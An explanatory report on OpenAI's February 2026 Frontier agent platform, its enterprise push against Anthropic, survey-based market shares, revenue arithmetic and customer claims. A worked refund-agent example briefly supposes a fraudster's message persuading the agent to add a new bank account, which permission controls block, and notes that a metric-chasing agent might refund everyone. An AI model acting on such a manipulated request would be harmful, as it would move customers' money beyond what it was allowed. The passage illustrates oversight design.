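# OpenAI's Frontier launch and the contest with Anthropic for business customers, 2025 to 2026

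## Business customers before Frontier, 2023 to January 2026

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, launched Frontier on 5 February 2026. Companies use the platform to build, run and manage AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Seetharaman (2026), in *OpenAI unveils AI agent service as part of push to attract businesses*, reported for Reuters that the launch was part of a broader effort to win business customers from rivals. The chief rival was Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which earns most of its revenue from companies. OpenAI had grown mainly through consumers, with hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT, most of them without paying. By the end of 2025, its early lead among business customers had shrunk or, by one much-quoted estimate, disappeared.

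### How AI companies sell to businesses

AI companies sell to businesses through staff accounts and through an API. With staff accounts, an employer pays a subscription for each employee to use ChatGPT or Claude directly. This per-seat pricing is the usual arrangement for office software. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own software send requests to a model. A grocery app, for example, can pass a shopper's question to the model and show the answer inside the app. For API use, the AI company usually charges by the amount of text the model processes, counted in tokens, or fragments of words.

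The difference matters for revenue because software can send requests day and night, so the bill isn't limited by the number of employees. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described API spending as growing "in direct proportion to outcomes delivered" (Friar, 2026). That is a seller's description, since the bill grows with the number of tokens used, whether or not the outcome is any good. Friar also wrote that OpenAI had added usage-based charges to its workplace subscriptions, which makes the two kinds of sale less distinct than they were.

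Agents increase token use. In a July 2025 market report, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025) explained that developers first designed language models to give a complete answer in one response, whereas an agent reasons through a problem and uses outside tools over many exchanges. For example, a chatbot asked about a software bug suggests a correction, while an agent opens the code, changes it, runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again, using tokens at each step.

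Many products called "agents" in 2025 did not work this way. Menlo Ventures' yearly survey that December, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, defined agents as systems in which a model plans and executes actions, observes the feedback and adapts. Only 16% of deployments at large companies and 27% at startups met that definition. Most of the rest ran a fixed sequence of steps around a single call to a model. The consultancy Deloitte, using a looser definition, found that 23% of companies already used agents and expected 74% to do so within two years. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s former head of sales is entering VC*, reported those figures and added that only 21% of the organisations had robust oversight of their agents.

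Nearly every revenue figure for these companies is based on annualised revenue, or run rate, which scales a recent month's or quarter's revenue up to a full year. If a company takes in $10 million in January and its monthly revenue grows by $10 million each month, it takes in $120 million in December. Its annualised revenue that month is 12 times $120 million, or $1.44 billion, but its actual revenue for the year is $780 million. The gap is wider for companies that grow faster.

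Friar's January 2026 post gave OpenAI's annual recurring revenue (ARR), a run-rate measure, as $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Two days later, TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI achieved record revenue thanks to tripled computing capacity, says CFO* (2026) presented the same numbers as revenue for each year, which they cannot have been. Fortune (2025), citing the technology news site The Information, had reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's annualised revenue had nearly doubled in seven months to $12 billion. If those were the first seven months of the year, and Friar's figures are for the end of each year, a rough estimate using straight lines between the points puts earned revenue for 2025 at about $12 billion, well short of $20 billion.

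### OpenAI's early lead and Anthropic's rise

When Aliisa Rosenthal, OpenAI's first commercial hire, became head of sales in June 2022, the company had a couple of sales representatives and a product that only developers used. Rosenthal told Goldman about asking Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, during the second week on the job why OpenAI had no application of its own. Lightcap replied, "Should we?" ChatGPT came out about six months later, and the sales organisation eventually grew to more than 300 people.

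On 1 March 2023 OpenAI let other companies build the model behind ChatGPT into their software through its API. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for business customers* (Kahn, 2023) lists Instacart, Shopify and Snap among the first to do so. On 28 August OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which gave large employers accounts for their staff. *Introducing ChatGPT Enterprise* (OpenAI, 2023) promised company-grade security and privacy, unlimited and faster access to GPT-4 (then OpenAI's best model), room for longer documents, and tools for analysing data. In October 2024 Friar told Bloomberg (2024) that roughly 75% of OpenAI's business still came from consumer subscriptions.

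OpenAI's lead among companies that build on models was already slipping. Menlo, whose estimates are the best known, gave OpenAI 50% of the business market for models in 2023, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%. Willison (2024) quoted the next year's edition, in which OpenAI had dropped to 34% and Anthropic had doubled to 24%. In the edition of 9 December 2025, Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%.

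Menlo attributed Anthropic's rise to programming. It said the rise began in June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5, which developers quickly preferred for writing code, and continued with Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025. The Claude 4 models and Claude Code, an agent that works inside a developer's own code, followed that spring. In July 2025 Menlo estimated Anthropic's share of the coding market at 42%, and five months later at 54%. It credited Claude Code with much of that increase. It put OpenAI's share at 21% both times. By Menlo's count, companies spent $550 million on AI coding tools in 2024 and $4 billion in 2025.

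Code suited the training methods of the time because running a program shows whether it works. A lab can have a model attempt many programming tasks, test each result automatically and reward the attempts that work. It cannot test legal advice or a marketing plan this way. Menlo called this training method "reinforcement learning with verifiers" and noted that it works particularly well where a computer can do the checking.

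Menlo's July survey found that only 11% of those building on models had switched to another company over the previous year, while 66% had upgraded within their existing provider and 23% had changed nothing. The market was growing so fast that OpenAI's share could fall a long way without many customers leaving, as new work went to Claude. Menlo valued business spending on model APIs at $3.5 billion in late 2024 and $12.5 billion for 2025. Multiplying those totals by OpenAI's shares gives about $1.2 billion and about $3.4 billion. The estimate is crude, since Menlo revised its definitions between editions, but it suggests that OpenAI's API business nearly tripled while its share fell.

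### Two surveys and their sponsors

For Menlo's December edition, an outside research firm surveyed 495 people in the United States who make decisions about AI at their companies, between 7 and 25 November 2025. Respondents reported what share of their AI work ran on each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each application, compared the results with published financial figures where it could find any, and presented them as approximate shares of spending. The July figures (Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20%) came from a smaller survey of 150 people and measured use rather than spending. OpenAI's apparent recovery from 25% to 27% may therefore reflect only the change in method.

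The December shares cover only API use. Menlo puts ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude for Work, which companies buy for their staff, in a separate category of office assistants. It estimates that companies spent $7.2 billion on that category but doesn't split the sum between vendors. Press accounts tend to omit that the shares cover only API use. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Enters a New Frontier*, for example, gave 27% as OpenAI's share of the total market.

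Menlo is also a large investor in Anthropic. It led Anthropic's Series D funding round and took part in the $3.5 billion Series E, which valued the company at $61.5 billion (Dataconomy, 2025). Menlo discloses the investment with an asterisk beside Anthropic's name. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) reported in *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* that OpenAI objected to the estimates because of this investment, and pointed to its more than one million business customers and sharp rises in their usage. The objection is fair, but OpenAI's figures do not rebut Menlo's, because a customer count is compatible with almost any market share. Kahn and colleagues also observed that OpenAI's survey of business users put no monetary value on the accounts.

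A rival estimate, published on 30 January 2026, came from a sponsor with the opposite interest. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reported a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in OpenAI and disclosed this near the top. The survey covered 100 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Of these, 78% used OpenAI's models in production (in live use, not just in trials), and 44% used Anthropic's. OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models.

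Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, found Anthropic ahead, while Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, found OpenAI ahead. Bias may have contributed, but the studies' designs differ enough to produce much of the gap without it. Andreessen Horowitz left out AI coding startups, which buy model use in bulk to power their products, while Menlo's weighting included applications from both startups and large companies. The 78% and 44% figures count companies, so one that runs a single small chatbot on GPT counts the same as one whose engineers use Claude all day. Andreessen Horowitz also selected its executives from a vendor's database by set criteria, not at random, and warned that the result may over-represent firms further along with AI. As a partial check, it cited a panel of about 1,000 companies from the data firm Yipit, which showed adoption of around 85% for OpenAI and near 55% for Anthropic.

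The two investors agree that Anthropic was gaining on OpenAI, and this finding is more reliable because an investor in OpenAI had no reason to invent it. Wang and colleagues recorded a larger gain for Anthropic since May 2025 than for any other leading lab, with Anthropic ahead in software development and data analysis. Their respondents expected spending to keep shifting away from OpenAI. They also found that 75% of Anthropic's customers had its newest models in production, against 46% of OpenAI's, because many companies had adopted OpenAI early for chatbots and customer support and saw no need to replace older models that still worked. Most of the companies (81%) used three or more families of models, so few large buyers had made a final choice.

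### Why OpenAI wanted business revenue

The main reason was the cost of computing. In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI signed a series of agreements for chips and data centres, which the Financial Times valued at about $1 trillion. Shortly after that estimate, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* asked Altman who would pay, and he replied, "I expect OpenAI revenue to pay for it." By December planned spending had reached $1.4 trillion, far more than OpenAI's revenue. Fortune had reported in September that OpenAI expected to burn through $115 billion in cash over several years, and in January 2026 SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* described OpenAI's computing costs as far above its sales.

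Friar argued that the spending would pay for itself. By her figures, OpenAI's computing capacity grew 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025, from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts, while its annualised revenue grew tenfold. She wrote that more computing in those years would have brought customers and revenue faster. Capacity and revenue did rise together, but each series has only three points, and the same pattern would appear if OpenAI bought capacity because it expected demand. The figures therefore don't show whether there will be enough demand for further capacity.

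ChatGPT brought in less money than the size of its audience might suggest. HCAMag's *OpenAI targets workplace professionals as enterprise AI demand surges*, drawing on the Canadian Press, reported that the product had 900 million weekly users in the spring of 2026 and that about 95% of them paid nothing. The other 5%, some 45 million people, would bring in around $11 billion a year at $20 a month, the price of the ordinary paid plan when Friar spoke to Bloomberg. Every question from a free user also uses computing power that OpenAI has to pay for. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) said that revenue from solving companies' problems can help fund free access for hundreds of millions of people.

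OpenAI's consumer revenue was also vulnerable to Google, which had the cash to undercut its rivals. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that Google might make its Gemini chatbot entirely free, which could wipe out OpenAI's consumer subscriptions. The researcher also thought OpenAI would lose its API business if Google built a better model, so selling to businesses would not fully protect it.

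Daniel Newman, who heads the research firm Futurum, told Kahn and colleagues that the largest opportunity lay with businesses that apply AI to their internal data and consume "trillions of tokens daily", and that this was the revenue that could finance OpenAI's computing. His argument depends on usage pricing. A $20 subscription brings in $20 however much the subscriber values the product, while a company pays more each month as it hands more work to agents. But serving those tokens also takes computing, so business revenue helps only to the extent that OpenAI charges more for a token than it costs to produce.

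### The turn to business customers

Altman announced the shift toward business customers on 6 October 2025, at a press conference after his keynote at OpenAI's developer conference in San Francisco. "You should expect a huge focus from us on really leaning into enterprise," he told journalists, according to Reuters' *OpenAI declares 'huge focus' on enterprise growth with array of partnerships*. The remark was later widely quoted in accounts of OpenAI's push for business customers.

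Much of what OpenAI showed that day was still aimed at consumers. Besides new partnerships across several industries, it launched Apps in ChatGPT, which lets other companies' services run inside a conversation. Someone looking for a house can call up the property site Zillow, which fills part of the screen and links to the user's own account. Altman told Stratechery that he did not see consumer and business AI as separate markets. He reasoned that people use Google both at home and at work, and said the two kinds of AI would "converge more than people think", apart from differences in security and access to data. Some evidence supports this view. Menlo found that 27% of spending on AI applications began with individual users rather than with a central purchasing decision, nearly four times the proportion for ordinary software.

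Eight weeks later, the priority seemed to shift back when Altman sent staff a memo on Monday 1 December declaring a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and asked employees to delay other efforts, including advertising and autonomous agents. He was responding to Google, whose Gemini 3 model had appeared in November to wide praise and whose Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million. Kahn and colleagues learned that the code red would last eight weeks, with one large product release in mid-December, the GPT-5.2 model, and a second at the end in late January.

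On paper, the memo delayed work on agents, which OpenAI would launch for businesses in February, but the conflict was probably smaller than it looks. Kahn and colleagues noted that the delay affected agents less than advertising and shopping. Business customers wanted better models anyway, since Menlo's July survey had found that they chose on performance, not price. Lightcap defended the code red in similar terms at a Fortune conference on 9 December. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*, quoted him as saying that for a company "doing a bazillion things, it's actually quite refreshing".

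At the same event, Lightcap acknowledged a gap between ChatGPT for employees and APIs for developers. OpenAI did not yet have tools that employees could direct and that also reached deep into a company's systems, the way a coding assistant works within an organisation's own code. Two months later, OpenAI launched Frontier to address that gap.

Altman had made much the same point a day earlier over lunch in New York with editors and heads of news organisations. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Enterprise Will Be a Top OpenAI Priority In 2026*, reported the conversation, citing several people who knew what was said. Altman told the room that selling to businesses would be a major priority for 2026, and that OpenAI faced an application problem there, not a training problem, meaning that its models were good enough but the products around them were not. That diagnosis is slightly at odds with a code red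 over a rival's model, which Altman played down, saying that the company had been through several and this one would end soon. Kantrowitz added that an agreement with Microsoft in October, which put some distance between OpenAI and its largest partner, gave OpenAI more freedom to build for businesses.

On 9 December OpenAI (2025) named Denise Dresser its chief revenue officer, in charge of selling to businesses and keeping them as customers. Dresser knew how very large companies buy. She had run Slack, the workplace messaging service, and before that had spent more than a decade building sales teams at Slack's owner Salesforce, which rents out software for managing customers.

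Barret Zoph, a researcher who had left OpenAI to co-found Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, returned in mid-January 2026 with two colleagues. Murati wrote that the startup had "parted ways" with Zoph, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). About a week later, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications, put Zoph in charge of the effort to sell AI to businesses. Goldman relayed the details from a memo that The Information had seen. ChatGPT, business products, the coding tool Codex and advertising would each get a general manager, to bring research, product and engineering closer together. Lightcap gave up product and engineering for business customers but kept the commercial side. Zoph left again after five months, according to AInauten's *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*,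 citing The Verge.

In January, Friar told CNBC that business customers made up about 40% of OpenAI's business and that she expected 50% by the end of the year, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Targets Enterprise Market With New AI Agent Platform*. Gizmodo reported that she made the forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos. She later told the Associated Press that the share had been about 20% when she joined in 2024. Applied to the annualised totals in her post, those percentages imply that business revenue grew from roughly $1.2 billion to $8 billion, while consumer revenue grew from about $4.8 billion to $12 billion. Business revenue was thus growing faster than consumer revenue, even as Menlo estimated that OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic.

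OpenAI also began to sell through companies whose software its target customers already used. On 20 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a three-year agreement with ServiceNow, whose software routes requests and approvals within large organisations and handles more than 80 billion workflows a year. If an employee types that a customer's complaint needs escalating, GPT-5.2 interprets the request, looks up the relevant data within that employee's permissions and decides on the next step. ServiceNow's system then moves the case through the approvals. SiliconANGLE cited a Wall Street Journal report that the deal included a revenue commitment from ServiceNow, and that its final value would depend on how many customers used the models. Customers would also have access to forward deployed engineers, who work inside a client's team to get agents running.

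Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for some 12,600 companies, followed on 2 February with a multi-year deal worth $200 million. The deal put OpenAI's models directly into Snowflake's products, so that customers could build agents on data they already kept there. Until then the relationship had run largely through Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snowflake bypasses Microsoft to strike $200M multiyear deal with OpenAI* (2026). The new contract gave OpenAI more direct access to Snowflake's customers, but it was not exclusive. Snowflake also has a $200 million partnership with Anthropic, and its customers were already processing trillions of Claude tokens a month. As with ServiceNow, OpenAI was supplying models for another company's product, but three days after the Snowflake announcement it launched its own platform, Frontier.

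## What OpenAI launched on 5 February 2026

Frontier was OpenAI's attempt to fill the gap that Lightcap and Altman had described in December, between chat accounts for employees and a bare API for developers. *Introducing OpenAI Frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) described a platform on which a company connects its data, runs agents, checks their work and controls what they may access. Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4.6 model the same day.

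Frontier combined products that OpenAI already sold, including ChatGPT Enterprise and two toolkits for building agents (the Agents SDK and AgentKit), with a new layer to connect them and engineers to fit everything to each customer's systems. An OpenAI spokesperson said on launch day that Frontier was not yet a packaged product on general sale, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI Frontier AI agent platform targets enterprises*.

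OpenAI calls the agents "AI coworkers" and takes much of its vocabulary from personnel management. Companies "hire" agents and put them through "onboarding", which means connecting them to company data and instructions. Feedback means scoring an agent's output and using the scores to improve it.

### Why OpenAI blamed deployment

OpenAI wrote that what held companies back "isn't model intelligence, it's how agents are built and run". An agent can use only the systems that someone has connected to it, so a company that adds agents one at a time ends up with many separate programs, each with its own connections and access rules to maintain. Fidji Simo told reporters that she had met this problem as chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises* (Goldman, 2026) reported that her teams assessed hundreds of software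 vendors and spent months integrating the tools they chose, then found that the tools did not work together.

OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment*, published in January 2026, defined "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them.

The main statistic in the Frontier announcement was that 75% of enterprise workers say AI helped them do tasks they could not do before. It came from OpenAI's own survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, published in December 2025. The workers were giving their opinion of AI at work in general, so their answers are some evidence that the models are useful but don't show that a model can run a business process unattended. According to the December report, the primary constraints were organisational readiness and implementation, ahead of model performance and tooling. With Frontier,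 OpenAI was selling tooling, but it also sent engineers to help with implementation.

Tim Law, an analyst at the research firm IDC, saw the same difficulty. He said companies were struggling to get from prototypes and single-step agents to processes that several agents carry out from end to end, according to *With ‘Frontier,’ OpenAI hopes to own the enterprise agent stack* (2026). That fits Menlo's finding that few deployments at large companies were agents in the full sense.

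The diagnosis is also convenient for a company that sells models, because it places the fault elsewhere. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* noted that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had made a similar case shortly before Simo did. Willison (2026) quoted the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who thought talk of a capability gap looked like a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI lacked "clear product-market fit", meaning a product that plainly meets a demand. Evans was writing about ChatGPT's ordinary users, so the remark applies only loosely to large companies. OpenAI itself qualified the diagnosis in the announcement, writing that deployments also teach it how the models need to change, so better models would presumably help too.

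### One complaint, layer by layer

*Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), OpenAI's post about its consulting partners, gives a short example of an agent at work. The agent resolves a customer's problem by reading the customer record, checking company policy, filing the update and escalating only when it needs to. Suppose a furniture retailer sets up such an agent, and a customer complains that the shop charged $640 twice for one sofa.

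**The interface.** People can reach agents through ChatGPT, OpenAI's web browser Atlas, or business software their company already uses. The agent picks up the sofa complaint in the ticketing system where the retailer's customer service staff work, so nobody has to open another program.

**Business context.** Frontier connects a company's data warehouses (central stores of its records), ticketing tools, internal applications and customer relationship management (CRM) system. OpenAI calls the result a semantic layer because it is meant to capture what the data mean as well as where they are. *OpenAI Frontier* (Ashley, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm Futurum, illustrates the need with the term "Gross Margin". If an agent cannot tell that "Gross Margin" in the CRM system is the same figure as in the accounting and planning software, it will either make something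 up or get stuck.

In the sofa case, the CRM system shows one order, while the payment system shows two charges under a different customer number. The agent needs the semantic layer to connect these records. It also needs the retailer's refund policy, under which duplicate charges qualify for a full refund and a supervisor must approve any refund above $500.

**Agent execution.** Frontier provides an environment in which agents work with files, run code and use tools. It can run on the customer's own machines, in the customer's cloud or on OpenAI's servers. The retailer might choose its own cloud to keep payment records there. VentureBeat reported that customers can also choose where to store their data. But an agent still has to send text to a model, and OpenAI did not explain in the announcement what would leave the customer's systems when an agent ran there. In the retailer's case, the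 agent runs a short script to compare the two charges. They are for the same amount, on the same card, 40 seconds apart, and the warehouse shipped only one sofa.

**Memory.** Agents in Frontier record past interactions and use them in later work. After several such complaints, the agent might note that the payment page froze on Saturday evening and charged some customers twice, and resolve the next case faster. But if it wrongly recorded that the shop always refunds delivery fees, it could keep refunding them until somebody noticed. OpenAI did not say in the announcement who could inspect or delete these memories. It later began building a "stateful" runtime with Amazon, an environment that keeps this kind of context between steps.

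**Identity and permissions.** Each agent has its own identity, comparable to a staff account, with explicit permissions. If an agent borrowed an employee's login, it would have all of that employee's access, and nobody could tell from the logs which of them had acted. With a separate identity, the retailer can let the agent read customer and payment records, update tickets and issue refunds, without letting it change anyone's bank details.

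Suppose the customer also asks the shop to send the refund to a new bank account. The agent tries to add the account, but the payment system rejects the request because the agent's identity lacks that permission. The rejection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so the system would still block the change if a fraudster's message persuaded the model to attempt it. The agent then passes that part of the request to an employee.

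The agent is allowed to issue refunds to the original card, but $640 is over the $500 limit, so it has to ask a person. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for the Agents SDK, describes one way to build such a check. A developer marks a tool as needing approval. The model can still propose to use the tool, but the run pauses until someone approves or rejects the action. The documentation gives the example of cancelling a customer's order. OpenAI did not say at launch whether Frontier handles approvals in the same way. If it does, a supervisor approves the proposed refund, and then the agent issues it, updates the CRM record and replies to the customer.

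If the sofa had cost $200, the agent would have finished the job without human approval. If it had misread the records and the customer had really bought two sofas, neither the permissions nor the approval rule would have caught the mistake. The agent might have escalated the case, but only if the model identified the evidence as unclear.

**Evaluation.** Frontier has built-in tools for finding such mistakes afterwards. VentureBeat described dashboards that show agents' success rates, accuracy and speed. *Management for Agents*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, inferred from OpenAI's promotional pictures that customers could also compare an agent's output with known correct answers, or have a language model judge a quality such as politeness. The retailer could check a sample of refunds against its payment records and have a model grade the tone of the replies. The choice of measure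 matters because an agent that refunded everyone would still close tickets quickly and please customers.

### Outside agents and missing details

The agents on Frontier can come from the customer's own developers, from OpenAI or from another vendor. The retailer could buy a complaints agent from a specialist company and use Frontier to give it business context and limit its access. Simo told reporters that Frontier's agents could work alongside those of competitors such as Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Lin's Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Unveils Frontier, a Product for Building 'AI Co-Workers'*.

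Accounts differed on how open Frontier was. *Management for Agents* described one interface for managing agents, whatever models they use. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had not made clear whether it would open Frontier to other companies' models and tools. OpenAI had promised only that outside agents would work with Frontier, so both accounts may be right. A customer might be able to use Frontier to supervise a finished agent that runs on Claude, but not to choose Claude for an agent it builds inside Frontier.

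OpenAI also said that Frontier used "open standards", which would let customers keep their existing data formats and applications. TechTarget could get details of only one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common method of linking agents to tools and data. OpenAI did not explain how Frontier builds the semantic layer, handles terms that two departments define differently, or enforces permissions on an agent that runs on another vendor's servers.

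The gaps were most serious in security. Ashley and colleagues found that the launch material referred generally to identity, privacy and compliance but described no security features specific to agents, and OpenAI's main security page did not yet list Frontier. They argued that OpenAI now had to show "that it can secure agents, not API calls". An agent can change records and move money, whereas an API call only returns text, so an agent's error or a successful attack on it has immediate effects. By November 2026 OpenAI's product page for Frontier described somewhat more, including detailed logs of agents' actions, and listed the security standards that the platform follows.

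### The engineers who install it

As in the ServiceNow deal, OpenAI pairs Frontier customers with forward deployed engineers. The spokesperson told TechTarget that these engineers would probably have to do "bespoke" work to connect Frontier to each company's infrastructure. At the furniture retailer, someone has to discover that the payment and CRM systems number customers differently. Someone also has to pick out the current refund policy from several outdated versions, get the finance department to agree to the $500 limit, and test the agent on past complaints. Little of this work depends on the model's intelligence, which supports OpenAI's diagnosis.

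The engineers also tell OpenAI's researchers where the models fall short. If agents keep misreading one type of invoice, for instance, the researchers can work on that weakness in a later model. This work also gives OpenAI a commercial advantage. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) observed that as the leading models become more alike, winning customers on model performance alone gets harder. By July 2026, when that article appeared, OpenAI had created a majority-owned subsidiary for this work and was assembling hundreds of engineers there.

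The drawback is cost, because an engineer who spends three months at an insurer can't work for anyone else during that time, while the same code can be sold to a thousand customers. Ashley and colleagues asked how OpenAI would get from "consultingware" to a product that scales. They suggested watching how quickly it could turn lessons from one customer into methods that worked for the next while keeping costs down. Eric Goodness of the research firm Gartner noted in *With ‘Frontier,’ OpenAI hopes to own the enterprise agent stack* that OpenAI is not a systems integrator, the kind of firm that installs and connects software for large companies, and thought it would need such firms as partners.

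### Customers, partners and price

OpenAI named six companies among the first to adopt Frontier:

- HP, which makes computers and printers
- Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software
- Oracle, which sells databases and business software
- State Farm, an insurer
- Thermo Fisher, which makes laboratory equipment
- Uber, the ride and delivery company

It added that dozens of existing customers, including the Spanish bank BBVA, the network equipment maker Cisco and the phone company T-Mobile, had "already piloted Frontier's approach". That wording is loose, since a company can try an approach without using the finished software. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* restated it more strongly, saying that dozens of companies had already adopted Frontier.

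State Farm was the only customer that OpenAI quoted. Joe Park, its chief digital information officer, said the partnership would help give thousands of employees and insurance agents better tools. He did not report any results. Unusually, Oracle was a customer that also sold its own AI agents. Lin reported that Oracle, Microsoft and the German software company SAP could offer their agents to customers through Frontier.

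A smaller group of "Frontier Partners" agreed to build products closely tied to the platform. Abridge and Ambience write up doctors' consultations, Clay finds and researches sales prospects, Decagon and Sierra make customer service agents, and Harvey makes software for lawyers. OpenAI argued that many such products fail because they cannot access the customer's data, and that each integration becomes a separate project. With Frontier, a company would connect its data once, and each partner's agent would use the same connection with suitable controls.

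Only a limited set of customers could use Frontier at launch. OpenAI promised broader availability "over the next few months" and told other interested companies to contact its sales staff. It did not disclose a price. Ashley and colleagues listed three possibilities: charging by use, a licence fee for each agent, or a fee for the whole platform. The choice affects who bears the risk of heavy use. If the furniture retailer pays by use, a surge in complaints raises its bill, whereas under a licence fee OpenAI pays for the extra computing. Without knowing the price or how many engineers' hours they would need, most companies could not work out whether Frontier would save them money.

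In the call with reporters, Simo predicted that by the end of 2026 "fleets of agents" would do most digital work at leading companies, with people directing the work.

### The published results

OpenAI opened the announcement with three success stories and added a longer one further down. It did not name the four customers, explain how the results were measured, or say that the agents ran on Frontier. It introduced the first three as examples from its work with more than one million businesses "over the past few years", and TechTarget reported that OpenAI's goal was for the six launch customers to match them. The stories are therefore better read as evidence of what agents had done for some OpenAI customers than as results from the new platform.

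OpenAI said that agents used throughout the sales process at a global investment company gave salespeople "over 90% more time" with customers. This is the easiest of the claims to misread, because the figure is an increase on the time they spent before, not a share of the working week. A salesperson who used to spend 10 hours of a 40-hour week with customers would now spend about 19, a substantial rise from 25% of the week to about 48%. One who used to spend two hours would now spend about four. OpenAI gave no starting point and didn't say whether the extra time led to more sales. Axios reported the claim as "90% more time back", which makes it easier to misread.

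OpenAI says agents at a large energy producer "helped increase output by up to 5%", adding more than $1 billion in revenue. If revenue rises in proportion to output, a 5% gain worth $1 billion implies that the producer's output was already worth about $20 billion. That is possible, since some energy companies are that large. But "up to" suggests that 5% was the best case, and if the average gain was 2%, the same $1 billion would require $50 billion of output. Profit probably rose by less than revenue, because producing more energy usually costs more. The word "helped" also means that other causes, such as new equipment or better maintenance, may have contributed. To isolate the effect of the agents, OpenAI would need to compare the sites that used them with similar sites that did not.

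The third customer, a major manufacturer, cut "production optimization work" from six weeks to one day. OpenAI did not say whether the six weeks were staff time or elapsed time. If people spent most of the six weeks waiting for one another's data, the labour saved might be a few days. The value of the change also depends on how often the factory does this work and whether the one-day plan is as good as the six-week plan.

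OpenAI gave more detail about a customer whose engineers investigated failed hardware tests. Agents gathered the logs, documents and code for each failure and identified the most likely cause, cutting the time per failure from about four hours to a few minutes. By OpenAI's account, millions of tests had failed, and engineers had spent thousands of hours a year, nearly half their time, looking for causes. If they spent 5,000 hours a year at four hours per failure, they could have investigated only 1,250. Either the engineers looked into a tiny fraction of the failures, or one investigation often explained a great many.

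An engineer who works 2,000 hours a year and spends half of them on failed tests contributes 1,000 hours, so 5,000 hours is the work of about five engineers. Agents may add more by examining failures that nobody had time for. But OpenAI reported only the agents' speed, not how often they were right, and a wrong diagnosis after five minutes could waste a day of an engineer's time. *OpenAI Frontier Promises AI Coworkers. Can Your Enterprise Deliver?* (Fisher, 2026) credited the result to "Frontier-powered agents", a stronger claim than OpenAI made.

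Axios also reported a technology company's claim that it saved 1,500 hours a month in product development. At roughly 160 working hours a month, that equals about nine full-time employees. The saving would be large for a company with 50 developers but hard to notice at one with 5,000.

This arithmetic does not disprove the claims, which are plausible as individual successes, especially the hardware case, where agents search through far more text than an engineer could read in the same time. But OpenAI chose a handful of examples from more than a million business customers, so they are not evidence of what a typical customer should expect. OpenAI also did not publish failed projects or costs for comparison.

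### Objections at launch

The most common objection was that Frontier would make companies too dependent on OpenAI. Tatyana Mamut, chief executive of Wayfound, told VentureBeat that companies did not want to commit while AI was changing so quickly, and that "nobody is signing multi-year contracts anymore". Wayfound sells tools for monitoring agents, so it probably benefits when customers mix suppliers. Her remark about contracts was too sweeping, because OpenAI had recently signed multi-year deals with ServiceNow and Snowflake, although those companies were building OpenAI's models into their own products. Her general point is consistent with Andreessen Horowitz's finding that most large companies used several families of models.

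InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches Frontier, a Platform to Build, Deploy, and Manage AI Agents* quoted a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News who preferred a control plane from a company that does not sell models. The control plane is the software that determines which agents exist and what each may do. The commenter argued that the model is only one component of an automated process and that the best model may change every few months, while the control plane should last much longer. A company that gets both from OpenAI may therefore find it hard to replace the model without also replacing the controls. In *OpenAI responds to Claude Cowork with its own platform* (2026), Arun Chandrasekaran of Gartner also warned about depending too heavily on one supplier and making a large initial investment with an uncertain return. Amazon's competing service, Bedrock AgentCore, already let customers choose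 among several companies' models.

OpenAI replied that Frontier uses open standards and accepts outside agents, so customers need not abandon anything they have already built. This answers part of the objection. If the furniture retailer connects its payment system through MCP, it can probably reuse that connection on another platform, and it can take its own agents with it. But over a year or two it would also build up definitions in the semantic layer, agents' memories, test results and permission settings. MCP does not provide a common format for moving these, and OpenAI did not describe a way to export them, so open standards help customers start using Frontier more than they help them leave. Lock-in was still a concern in June 2026, when Forrester's *OpenAI’s Proposed IPO Opens a Trifecta of Opportunities For Them* advised companies to adopt AI faster but to prepare for a future without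 lock-in.

Frontier might, however, reduce a company's dependence on its existing software suppliers. Constellation Research saw this as a possible attraction in *OpenAI launches OpenAI Frontier, aims to be AI agent orchestrator*, but thought the big cloud companies looked more neutral than OpenAI. Investors were already worrying that week about a separate question, whether agents would replace business software altogether.

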